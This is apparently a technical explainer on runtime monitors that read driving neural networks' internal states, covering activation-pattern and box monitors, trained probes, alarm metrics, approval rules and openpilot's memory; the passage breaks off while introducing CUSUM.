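# Runtime monitoring of neural network internal states for safety assurance in automated driving

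## How a driving network computes and what a monitor can read

Runtime monitoring means running a second program alongside a working system to raise an alarm when the system becomes unreliable. In automated driving, the system is usually a neural network, a program that has learned from examples how to turn camera images into a path, a steering command or a map of the lanes ahead. A monitor can check the network's output. It can also read the intermediate values the network computes, which are normally hidden, and may then be able to raise an alarm while the output still looks normal.

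Research on monitors that read internal values goes back to at least 2018. In June 2026, the United Nations adopted common safety requirements for automated driving systems and a shared method for validating them (UN News, 2026). How much a regulator should ask manufacturers to expose, record or test depends on what information a monitor can get from internal values that it could not get more easily elsewhere.

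### From camera frame to path

A camera frame reaches the network as a long list of numbers giving the brightness of each colour at each pixel. The network passes this list through a series of layers, each applied to the output of the one before. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) defines a layer as a function that takes one list of numbers and returns another, possibly of a different length. Within a typical layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies the incoming numbers by weights learned in training, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum. One common rule, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The rule's output is the unit's activation for that input.

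A driving network's internal state, also called its latent or intermediate representation, is all the values it computes between input and output. VAD, for example, is a research network that plans a car's path directly from camera images. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) lists what a monitor can read at each stage of VAD: image features, then a view of the scene from above, then a planning state of 512 numbers. Half of these numbers describe the car in relation to other road users, and half describe it in relation to the map. The output is a path of six points on the ground over the next three seconds, or 12 numbers.

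The output head, the last part of a network, computes the path from the planning state. Heads turn the internal state into something the rest of the car can use, and they differ with the task. LaneSegNet, the other network that Advani and colleagues study, takes in images from seven cameras, and its head produces lane segments with their centre lines and edges.

A car also needs memory, since a cyclist who disappears behind a van is still there. A network with memory computes

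$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = g(h_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the camera frame at step $t$, $h_t$ the internal state, $y_t$ the output, $f$ the body of the network and $g$ the output head. The part of $h_{t-1}$ that $f$ uses at the next step is the recurrent state. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, use a more general notation, in which both the plan and the internal values depend on everything the network has observed up to time $t$.

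A disturbance can persist in a network's recurrent state after the frame that caused it. Suppose one number in that state keeps nine tenths of its value from each frame to the next, and a flash of glare in one frame adds 1 to it. At 20 frames per second, about 0.12 of the disturbance remains a second later.

### How an output head can hide a failure

Suppose a network's internal state has only two numbers, and its head multiplies the first by ten to get a steering angle in degrees and ignores the second. The states (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 5.0) then both steer the car by one degree. If the second number never rose above 1 during training, the state (0.1, 5.0) is far outside anything that training produced. No monitor that reads only the current steering command can detect this, because the command is the same for both states. A monitor that reads the internal state can detect it with one line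 of code that raises an alarm if the second number exceeds 1.

Whether that alarm is useful depends on what $f$ does next. If $f$ adds a tenth of the second number to the first at the next frame, and the new image changes nothing else, the ordinary state produces a steering angle of 1.2 degrees and the strange one produces 6 degrees. This is a masked failure, because it began in the internal state while the output still looked normal. But if $f$ never uses the second number again, the value 5.0 is harmless and the alarm is false.

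With a real network, nobody knows in advance which of these holds, and the start of a masked failure is hard to determine even afterwards. Liang and colleagues label their driving data by the time of the recorded crash or violation, and they note that these labels do not mark the exact onset of an unsafe internal state. Such an experiment can show that an alarm came before a visible failure, but not how long the failure had been under way inside the network.

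A weight matrix that returns fewer numbers than it receives always has directions in which the input can change without affecting the result. These directions form the null space. In the two-number toy network, the null space is the second number. If VAD's head were a single linear layer from 512 numbers to 12, its null space would have at least 500 independent directions. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) proposes measuring, during operation, how much of a layer's input falls into the null space and flagging any input for which that share is large.

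Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, tested how much a detector loses by ignoring what the last layer discards. The task was to pick out images unlike those used to train an image classifier, whose last layer turns a long list of features into one score per class. On a set of texture images, a detector that used only the angle between the features and the directions the last layer uses achieved an AUROC of 0.955, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. That beat the detectors that used the class scores. On nature photographs, where the differences between classes are subtle, detectors that used only the features did worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the lack of class information. Their own detector combines features and class scores, and it averaged 0.909 over four image sets, against 0.866 for the best earlier method. So the discarded part of an internal state carries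 information about unfamiliar inputs, at least in classifiers of still images. These results don't show whether it can also warn of a driving failure.

### The data-processing argument

There is a short argument that reading the internal state can only help. If the head computes $y$ from $h$ alone, a monitor that reads $h$ can run the head itself, obtain $y$, and apply whatever rule the output-reading monitor would have applied. It has every option its rival has, and more. Information theory knows the general statement as the data-processing inequality. Write $c$ for the true answer to the question of whether a failure is coming. Then

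$$I(h; c) \ge I(y; c),$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, also prove the matching result for decisions between two classes. An ideal classifier, meaning one that knows the true probabilities and always picks the likelier class, never makes more errors on the original data than on anything computed from the data.

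But the network computes $h$ from camera frames, so an ideal monitor with access to all the frames would do at least as well as one with access to $h$. The reason to monitor internal states is therefore practical, since the monitor can reuse the hard work the network has already done to find cars and lanes in the pixels.

Trained monitors are also far from ideal. Turgeman and Tirer study a simple classifier that estimates the centre of each class from $N$ examples and assigns a new case to the nearer centre. The data form two round clouds in $d$ dimensions. With $S$ as the squared ratio of half the distance between the centres to the spread of each cloud, the probability of error is approximately

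$$Q\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N} + \frac{d}{2SN} + \frac{d}{4SN^2}}}\right),$$

where $Q(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The error grows with $d$. They prove that for any finite and balanced set of examples, compressing the data to fewer dimensions lowers this error, provided the compression keeps the centres equally far apart. VAD's sizes give a feel for the effect. With $S = 1$ and 100 examples per class, the formula gives an error of about 30 per cent for 512 numbers and about 17 per cent for 12, while the ideal classifier errs 16 per cent of the time. Failures are rare, so someone who trains a monitor may well be in this position, with many internal numbers and few examples. The proviso matters, though. A head that throws away the second number of the toy state has thrown away the very thing that separated the two cases.

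The inequality also assumes that the baseline monitor reads only $y$. In practice, it can also read the car's speed, the navigation command and the outputs of the last few seconds, and $h_t$ may not contain all of these. Advani and colleagues gave their baseline 24 numbers for VAD: 12 for the path, nine for the car's own motion and three for the command. Even an ideal monitor has no guaranteed advantage over this baseline if it reads only $h$. In theory, adding $h$ to the 24 numbers cannot make an ideal monitor worse. The incremental value of the internal state is how much adding $h$ improves a trained monitor, which only experiments can measure.

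### Novelty scores and trained probes

A novelty score measures how far the current internal state lies from the states that occurred in training. If the second number in the toy network averaged 0.5 in training with a standard deviation of 0.2, then a value of 5.0 is 22.5 standard deviations from the average. Real states have hundreds of numbers that vary together, so Advani and colleagues first compress them to 128 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. They then fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training states and score a new state by how improbable it is under that mixture. Cheng and colleagues had earlier used a cruder description of the state, recording only which units were on. None of these scores requires examples of failure. But because they measure only unfamiliarity, a harmless hot-air balloon beside the road may set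 off the alarm, while a familiar kind of junction that the network always gets wrong will not. The compression also drops directions in which the training states hardly varied, and Wang and colleagues built their detector on just such directions.

A probe is a small model trained to predict a coming failure from the driving network's internal state, while the network stays unchanged. Liang and colleagues mark a frame as positive if a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation or a departure from the route follows within two seconds, and they train the probe to tell positive frames from the rest. The simplest probe multiplies each internal number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A probe can detect warning signs in common states, which a novelty score would miss, but it learns only about the failures in its training data. If the second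 number in the toy network had no bearing on failures while it stayed below 1, training would give it no weight, and the probe would raise no alarm at (0.1, 5.0).

### Measuring how good an alarm is

Most monitors produce a score for every frame, and an engineer sets the threshold at which the score triggers an alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the quality of the scores without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a random failure case scores higher than a random normal case. For example, two frames that precede a failure might score 0.9 and 0.4, while three normal frames score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The failure frame scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a failure frame and a normal frame, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

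With the threshold at 0.5, this monitor raises an alarm in one of the three normal frames, a false-positive rate of one third. It catches one of the two failure frames, a recall of one half. Liang and colleagues compare monitors at thresholds that keep the false-positive rate at or below 5 per cent. Their simulator runs at 20 frames per second, so a 5 per cent rate means false alarms in 3,600 of the 72,000 frames in an uneventful hour. When failures are rare, false alarms can also far outnumber correct ones. If 100 frames in 100,000 precede a failure, a monitor with a 5 per cent false-positive rate and a recall of one half gives 50 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about one alarm in a hundred is right. The AUROC stays the same however rare failures become, so a high value alone is little guide to how many of the monitor's alarms would be false in a car.

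Lead time is the time between a correct alarm and the failure it warned of. An alarm at frame 176 before a collision at frame 200 gives 24 frames, or 1.2 seconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second covers 36 metres. Liang and colleagues count a missed failure as a lead time of zero, so one warning of 1.2 seconds and one miss average 0.6 seconds. Other researchers may average only over the failures they caught, which makes a monitor that misses many failures look better than it is. The two-second window also limits the measured lead time, because earlier alarms get no credit.

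### Driver assistance, approval and the safety case

How much lead time is enough depends on who has to react, and the main legal distinction is between driver assistance and an automated driving system (ADS). With driver assistance, the human remains the driver even if the car steers and brakes. An ADS performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, for instance on motorways. On the scale of the engineering body SAE, an ADS begins at Level 3, where the person may look away from the road but must take over in some situations. The new UN rules apply from that level upwards, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The distinction is becoming harder for drivers to see. In January 2026, UN delegates endorsed rules that let assistance systems overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation, and with hands off the wheel on motorways,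 according to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). The international motoring federation FIA warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that people can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving. An alarm two seconds ahead might help a driver who is watching the road but is of little use to someone reading a book, so an ADS would probably have to act on such an alarm itself.

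Type approval is an authority's approval of a vehicle type before sale. According to ETSC's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*, authorities in the European Union verify that a vehicle meets the standards before the manufacturer may market it. Regulation (EU) 2018/858 governs this process and also brings UN vehicle regulations into the EU system (EUR-Lex).

The United States relies on self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) approves nothing in advance, according to its *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2016). In a letter to an engineering consultant, NHTSA's chief counsel Rice (1990) wrote that certification may in appropriate situations rest on engineering judgment or computer simulation instead of a physical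 test, as long as the manufacturer exercises due care. NHTSA has also run its own compliance testing programme since 1968.

A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for its stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the UN drafters chose this approach over a single performance threshold. Safety cases can be used under either legal model. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before the US Congress, would have manufacturers certify their own systems against a safety case. According to Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026), the bill was still awaiting a full committee vote in May. In a safety case, a runtime monitor would serve as evidence for a particular claim, such as that the car identifies when its lane detection has become unreliable and slows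 down in time. The manufacturer would have to argue that the monitor's false-positive rate and lead time in tests are good enough to support that claim on the road.

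## Recorded neuron patterns as a check on a highway car detector

In 2018, Cheng and colleagues introduced an early monitor based on a network's internal states. They recorded which neurons switch on when the network handles its training images correctly. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if a new image produces a pattern unlike any on record. A line of later monitors builds on this method, which assumes that an unfamiliar internal state means a wrong output. In later experiments, this was true only some of the time.

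### Building the record

The engineer first chooses a layer near the output, where neurons tend to respond to large features of the scene instead of edges and spots of colour. The trained network then processes its training images again. For each image the network classifies correctly, the monitor records a 1 for every neuron in the chosen layer with an activation above zero and a 0 for every other neuron, and stores this pattern under the image's class. On the road, the monitor compares each new pattern with those stored for the class the network predicts, so if the network misclassifies a scooter as a car, the monitor searches the car patterns.

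Suppose the layer has five neurons, and the training images of cars produced only two patterns, 11010 and 11000. A new image that the network calls a car gives the activations 0.7, 0, 0, 2.1 and 0, which become the pattern 10010. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions in which they differ. The new pattern is at distance 1 from 11010 and distance 2 from 11000, so the monitor raises an alarm if its tolerance is 0 but not if it is 1. The pattern 00101 is at distance 4 from the nearest recorded pattern, so it raises an alarm at any tolerance below 4.

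To save space, Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a branching chart of yes-or-no questions about one neuron at a time. The chart merges branches that lead to the same answers and omits questions that make no difference. The two car patterns differ only in the fourth neuron, so the chart skips that neuron and represents both patterns as 110x0, where x means either value. To add a tolerance of 1, the program replaces the value of each other neuron with x in turn, which gives x10x0, 1x0x0, 11xx0 and 110xx. Checking a pattern takes at most one question per neuron, however many patterns the chart holds. But the accepted region grows quickly with the tolerance. Of the 32 possible patterns, the monitor accepts 2 at a tolerance of 0, 10 at a tolerance of 1 and 22 at a tolerance of 2.

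Decision diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues keep only the neurons with the most influence on the score of the predicted class and let the rest take any value. If the layer feeds straight into a linear output, a neuron's influence is its weight. Monitoring only these neurons can miss masked failures. In the toy network described earlier, this rule would drop the second number, the only one that showed something was wrong.

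### Digits, stop signs and the car in front

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on two public image sets. One network read handwritten digits and misclassified 1.19 per cent of the test images. The monitor covered all 40 neurons in that network's last hidden layer. The other network read German traffic signs and misclassified 3.27 per cent. For that network, the monitor covered only the stop sign and 21 of the layer's 84 neurons. The table gives the published percentages as numbers of images, assuming 10,000 digits and 240 traffic-sign images, a sample size that fits the percentages exactly.

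| Tolerance | Digits: alarms | Digits: errors caught, of 119 | Stop sign: alarms | Stop sign: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 79 | 8 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 36 | 7 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 7 |
| 3 | not tested | not tested | 11 | 6 |

On the digits, raising the tolerance from 0 to 2 cut false alarms from 684 to 41 but increased missed errors from 37 to 100. Cheng and colleagues emphasise that the monitor then raises no alarm for 99.4 per cent of images and that nearly a third of its alarms are correct, but it also misses five errors in six. On the stop sign, a tolerance of 3 removed 66 of the 71 false alarms and lost only two of the eight errors caught, though with so few errors a single image changes the result noticeably. The right tolerance evidently depends on the network. Cheng and colleagues propose setting it with labelled images held back from training, raising it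 until alarms and errors tend to coincide.

Cheng and colleagues' driving application was a front-car detector for automated highway driving. One component finds the vehicles in the camera image and another finds the lanes. A third, the neural network they monitored, picks out the vehicle directly ahead or reports that there is none. They describe this layout but give no error or alarm rates, so the highway case is no evidence of how well the monitor works. The layout also limits what the monitor could catch, because the selecting network receives only lane positions and vehicle outlines. If the vehicle finder misses a stationary lorry on an otherwise empty road, the selecting network gets the same input as it would for a clear road, so the monitor finds nothing unusual in its internal state.

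### Ranges instead of on and off

An on-off pattern ignores how strongly a neuron responds. The toy network's states (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 5.0) both have the pattern 11, so Cheng and colleagues' monitor could not distinguish them. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) instead recorded the smallest and largest value of each neuron. In their worked example, the training inputs of one class gave values from 0 to 0.04 in the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 in the second, and these limits form a box. If the network assigns a new input to that class but the neurons give 0.02 and 0.45, the monitor raises an alarm because 0.45 is above the second neuron's upper limit.

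A single box can include states that never occurred in training. If some training states lie near (0, 0) and the rest near (1, 1), the smallest box containing them all also includes (0, 1), even though no training state was near it. Henzinger and colleagues therefore group each class's states into clusters and fit a box to each cluster. They can also enlarge the boxes, much as Cheng and colleagues raise the tolerance. In a test on digits, they used five classes for training and held back the other five as novelties. Enlarging the boxes by 9 per cent was enough to remove every false alarm.

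Boxes are quicker to check than decision diagrams. On the digits, the box monitor took 2 seconds to check 10,000 images across four layers, while the on-off monitor took 17 seconds for one layer. The on-off monitor ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. Building the boxes took 8 seconds, compared with 48 for the decision diagram, but the 8 seconds exclude clustering, which took about 159 seconds.

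Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor never raises an alarm on an image used to build it. They also prove that once the boxes have converged, meaning no further image of a known class would enlarge them, the monitor never raises an alarm on a correct prediction. On a public road, nobody can establish that the boxes have converged, because new kinds of scene keep appearing. Neither property covers a wrong output whose internal state falls inside a box.

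Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) have since combined the two methods in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. For fully connected networks, they cluster the training images by the Hamming distance between on-off patterns and fit a box to each cluster. Their monitor counts how many values fall outside the best-fitting box, which gives a graded score instead of a yes or no.

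### What the robustness proof guarantees

In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) monitored a network that turned camera images into waypoints on a laboratory race track. Slight changes in daylight could cause false alarms. Cheng considered a false-positive rate of around 1 per cent too high for automated driving.

The robust version records, for each training image, the range of states that a slightly altered image could produce. Suppose a neuron computes $a - b$, and a training image gives $a = 0.50$ and $b = 0.45$. If each input may change by up to 0.1, the neuron's value can be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.25. A box monitor widens its limits to include that range. An on-off monitor stores the neuron as x, since it could be on or off. Cheng's program computes these ranges layer by layer through the network.

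The engineer chooses the layer $p$ at which the alterations occur, with $p = 0$ for the pixels themselves, and the largest alteration $\Delta$. Write $G^p_j(v)$ for the $j$-th value at that layer when the network receives input $v$. Cheng proves that if the monitor raises an alarm for $v$, then no training input $v'$ satisfies

$$|G^p_j(v) - G^p_j(v')| \le \Delta \quad \text{for every } j.$$

Equivalently, an image that stays within $\Delta$ of some training image in every value never sets off an alarm. But the absence of an alarm does not show that a similar training image exists, because the computed ranges can be wider than the true ones and the boxes admit combinations that never occurred. Neither an alarm nor its absence shows whether the output is correct. The guarantee can even work against safety, because if an attacker changes the network's output by altering a training image by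 less than $\Delta$, the monitor will not react. $\Delta$ is also a poor measure of similarity as people judge it, since moving the camera by a few centimetres can change many pixels by a large amount.

On the track, the robust version cut the false-positive rate from 0.62 to 0.125 per cent. At 20 frames per second, that would reduce false alarms from about 446 to 90 an hour. Cheng reports that detection of darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed roughly the same, but does not give the rates. Some other monitors in the experiment had no false alarms but raised few alarms of any kind.

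### Monitors for detectors that miss objects

A network that has to find every road user in a scene is harder to monitor than one that classifies a single image, because a missed pedestrian leaves no output to check. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies boxes to a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. The monitor checks the internal values belonging to each runway the network detects, so it has nothing to compare if the network detects none.

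Other researchers read the activation maps of the whole scene, which are grids showing how strongly one kind of feature appears at each place. Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, did this for a detector that uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They found the early layers more informative than the last one, the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues had assumed for classifiers. This is probably because early layers keep the fine spatial detail that sparse laser measurements require. These monitors are usually probes trained on scenes labelled by whether the detector missed something.

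Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained a probe to recognise images in which a camera detector had missed at least one vehicle or person. The probe used four layers at once and learned how much weight to give each. They compared it with a probe on the last layer alone and with a monitor that used only the detector's confidence scores. KITTI and BDD100K are public driving-image datasets, and DETR and Faster R-CNN are widely used detectors.

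| AUROC | Confidence scores only | Last layer | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

On KITTI, the internal states clearly helped. On BDD100K, which is larger and more varied, the last layer alone did slightly worse than the confidence scores, and using four layers gained only 0.007 and 0.015. None of these monitors combined internal states with confidence scores, so the comparison does not measure how much internal states add to those scores. A higher AUROC also did not always mean fewer misses at the chosen threshold. On KITTI with DETR, the four-layer probe missed 21 per cent of the images with errors, while the last-layer probe missed only 6 per cent.

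The lidar results are weaker. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) looked for missed road users in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long ahead of the car. Their best probe used early and middle layers over four successive frames and reached an AUROC of 0.704, against 0.686 with a single frame. When set to catch 95 per cent of frames with a miss, it also raised an alarm in 75.9 per cent of frames without one. On the test set of 918 frames with a miss and 5,101 without, that gives about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones. About 18 per cent of alarms would be correct, compared with 15 per cent for random alarms. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend the monitor only as a lightweight addition to other evidence.

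### Strange but right, familiar but wrong

Cheng's and Henzinger's monitors measure novelty, but a car needs warning of errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) examines how much the two can differ. In one of its examples, an image classifier correctly recognises a cat in a badly overexposed photograph, and a perfect novelty detector would reject that correct answer. In another, the classifier misclassifies a frog in an ordinary photograph, and the detector would accept the error.

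In their tests, the classifier was right on 93.7 per cent of the original images and on 55.2 per cent after a strong increase in brightness. At these rates, with 10,000 images of each kind, a detector that flagged every brightened image and no original would catch 4,480 errors, but it would also reject 5,520 correct answers and miss the 630 errors among the originals.

Guérin and colleagues simulated such perfect detectors on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, using two networks for each set. When the images showed classes absent from training, the detectors typically missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors. They missed more when the images were blurred, brightened, pixelated or altered by an attacker. The real box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues caught 75 per cent of errors on average, and 68 per cent of its alarms were correct. Leaving misclassified training images out of the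 record, as both Cheng and Henzinger had done, raised the share of errors caught to 77 per cent. These test sets contained many unfamiliar images, so on an ordinary drive a larger share of the alarms would probably be false.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six monitors and found that the ranking changed with the task. The box monitor was clearly the most cautious when they counted errors, but not when they counted novelties. Testing a monitor only on unfamiliar scenes therefore gives a manufacturer little evidence that it would catch the network's mistakes.

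The gap can be even wider for object detectors. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested whether novelty scores could predict when a detector would miss a person in everyday photographs. Three scores computed from the detector's internal state reached AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.543, barely better than guessing. One of them was adapted from the method by Wang and colleagues, which had done well at recognising unfamiliar images. Two of the three did better on drawings, tattoos, bad weather and other unusual material, reaching 0.662 and 0.689. Novelty scores seem to be useful warnings mainly in unusual scenes, but many misses happen in ordinary ones.

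Zimmermann and colleagues' own monitor scored 0.929 on the everyday photographs and 0.803 on the unusual material. Unlike the novelty scores, it learned from labelled misses and compared the detector's internal state with that of DINO, a separate general-purpose vision network. Because of these advantages, the result does not show how well the detector's internal state would work alone. Among the unusual images that the monitor accepted, the detector found only 34.2 per cent of the people, against 29.1 per cent with no monitor. The paper's conclusion gives 85 per cent for both kinds of image, which contradicts its own results.

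The comparison in *TRIM* is closer to driving and better isolates the effect of the labels. Both methods used the same internal values from single frames. Distance to the nearest error-free training states gave an AUROC of 0.617, and a probe trained on labels of past misses gave 0.679. The labels helped, but the signal was still not strong.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes instead checking whether the internal state contains the features on which the output is known to rely. If those features are missing, the system should discard the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the output's confidence is high. A strange but harmless state would then pass, and so would the toy network's masked failure, because that network's head does not rely on the out-of-range number.

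## The recurrent state of openpilot and the detection of changes over time

Most of the monitors described so far check one image at a time, although a network with memory can carry an error from one image to the next. Few manufacturers let outsiders inspect that memory, but comma.ai does, because its driver assistance software, openpilot, is open source. Owners run it on a small camera device that they fit to their cars. According to the company's home page, *make driving chill*, openpilot runs in more than 30,000 cars, with about 414 million miles driven.

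In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai and openpilot after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe* reports that the regulator plans to obtain data on the system's status in each crash.

### From a fed-back memory to a two-second window

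Until release 0.10 in 2025, openpilot drove with a single network called Supercombo. comma.ai published the network but not its training data, so Chen, Tang and colleagues (2022) rebuilt it in *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device*. In the version they studied, an image network condenses two consecutive camera frames into 1,024 numbers. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a layer with memory, combines these numbers with information stored from earlier frames. Output heads then produce five candidate paths of 33 points each, along with lane lines, road edges and the position and speed of vehicles ahead. The software picks the path with the highest confidence. In *an architecture for life* (2021), comma.ai's founder George Hotz, writing as geohot, describes the same three stages.

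The GRU in Chen and colleagues' version has a memory of 512 numbers. According to kvynlim's *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, an unofficial summary of the code, openpilot's own network took the memory from the previous frame as an input alongside the new images. The surrounding program therefore saved this vector after each frame and passed it back with the next, 20 times a second.

A GRU updates each number in its memory by the rule

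$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is a new value computed from the current image features and the old memory. The gate $z_t$, which the network also computes afresh for each frame, lies between 0 and 1. When it is close to 0, the old number stays almost unchanged whatever the camera shows.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a study of openpilot's lane centring, explains that lane lines change little from one frame to the next, so a memory makes the network's estimate of them steadier. In its release notes for *openpilot 0.9.0*, comma.ai blames this memory, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), for lag and slow reactions to sudden changes. That release replaced the GRU's single running summary with a fixed-length history of feature vectors from recent frames. The network now reads the whole history at every step.

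The current design keeps this idea. According to *openpilot 0.11*, the notes for a 2026 release, a vision network turns the camera images into features, and a small transformer determines how the car drives. The transformer covers two seconds at five frames a second, or about ten frames at a time. Since *openpilot 0.10.3*, it has used causal attention, which lets each frame draw on earlier frames but not later ones.

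Today's openpilot no longer has a recurrent state like the GRU's. Its memory holds feature vectors, each computed from the images of its own moment, so an error in one vector does not alter the next, and the faulty vector drops out after two seconds. In a GRU, a number that keeps 99 per cent of its value at each frame still holds two thirds of a disturbance after two seconds and 30 per cent after six. The two-second window limits only the network's own memory, so if the error has already moved the car towards the edge of its lane, the car is still there when the window has cleared.

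### What the software already makes visible

Anyone can download openpilot, run its networks on a recorded drive and read every activation. The features from the vision network are even easier to read. Since release 0.10, the vision and driving networks have been separate files, as kvynlim describes, so ordinary software has to pass the features from one to the other. A monitor could read them at that point without changing either network.

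The software also outputs much more than a path. Supercombo's 11,337 output numbers included lane lines, road edges, up to three vehicles ahead and a standard deviation for each estimate. The lane-line confidence can serve as a reference for judging other cars' systems. In version 0.11, the lane lines and road edges are for display only, and the driving network does not use them. Much like a probe's readings, they translate part of the vision network's internal state into something a person can check. Well-placed lane lines on the screen show a driver that the vision network has found the lane, but not that the driving network will follow it.

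### How memory hides a failure

Suppose slush covers the lane markings and the GRU's gate closes, so the network keeps its last estimate of a straight lane with the car in the middle. This is what the memory is for on a straight road. But suppose the road then bends with a radius of 500 metres while the car continues straight at 25 metres per second. The car is 0.6 metres off the lane centre after one second and 2.5 metres off after two. Sato and colleagues calculate that 0.735 metres is enough to take a typical car out of an American highway lane, and this car reaches that offset after 1.1 seconds. Throughout, the reported lane is smooth, centred and consistent with the previous frame, so a monitor that looks for jumps in the output has nothing to detect. The image features, however, may well have changed as soon as the markings disappeared.

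An experiment in *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (Hu, 2022) suggests how long a network can drive from memory. Hu's network, MILE, drives in the CARLA simulator using images from a front camera, but it can also predict its own next internal state and action without an image. Hu alternated between normal driving and stretches without images, and the network's driving performance held up with as much as 30 per cent of the drive unseen. This is useful when low sun blinds the camera, but it also means that the driving can look normal while the camera contributes nothing.

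MILE computes a quantity that might reveal such a situation. It predicts a probability distribution for its next internal state before each new image and computes an updated one after the image arrives. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two measures how much information the image added beyond the prediction. Hu uses this divergence to train the network. A monitor could track it on the road, where high values would mean that the camera image no longer matches the network's memory. The divergence might stay low if the image carries no usable information, so the monitor would also have to check the image itself.

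### How memory prolongs a failure

A single bad frame can barely move the car off course, because the openpilot version that Sato and colleagues studied can change the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds, or 1.25 degrees before the next camera frame. Even a wildly wrong steering command from one frame moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres at 72 kilometres per hour. To push the car out of its lane, the researchers had to mislead the network frame after frame. Their road patch, patterned to resemble dirt, succeeded in more than 97.5 per cent of attempts across 80 scenarios from real drives. On average, the car left its lane in under 0.903 seconds, while a driver takes about 2.5 seconds to react to a hazard.

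A corrupted memory could do the same from a single bad frame, because the error stays in memory after the images return to normal. An obvious remedy is to clear the memory often, and Hu tested how this affects driving. In one arrangement, MILE started from an empty state at every new frame and recomputed it from the last 12 observations, which cover about 2.4 seconds. In another, it carried its state forward through the whole drive. Hu then repeated the second arrangement with random noise added to the carried state. The table also includes a simpler network from the same thesis that had no memory. The driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions, and the reward measures how well the car keeps to its lane and speed from moment to moment.

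| Arrangement | Driving score | Reward | Updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| State recomputed from 12 observations | 61.1 | 7,621 | 6.2 |
| State carried forward | 62.1 | 7,532 | 43.0 |
| State carried forward, with noise | 48.8 | 3,603 | 43.0 |
| No memory | 59.6 | 6,630 | not given |

Carrying the state forward worked as well as recomputing it and ran seven times as fast. Hu added noise to the memory to rule out the possibility that the network had learned to ignore its memory. The noise would then have made no difference, but it cut the reward by half. The network with a noisy memory even drove worse than the one with no memory. Hu kept the noise on throughout the drive, so the experiment does not show how long the effect of one brief disturbance would last.

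The size of the state also mattered. The state in the table is a vector of 512 random variables. When Hu replaced it with grids of about 37,000 or more, carrying the state forward led to much worse driving than recomputing it. Hu suspects that the larger networks had not learned to discard information that was no longer relevant. A manufacturer would therefore have to test each network for this weakness, since good recovery in one network is little evidence of good recovery in another.

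### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

A stale memory may make each frame look only slightly unusual. A monitor can still detect it by adding up the evidence over time. The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which goes back to the 1950s. The monitor computes

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \text{score}_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0,$$

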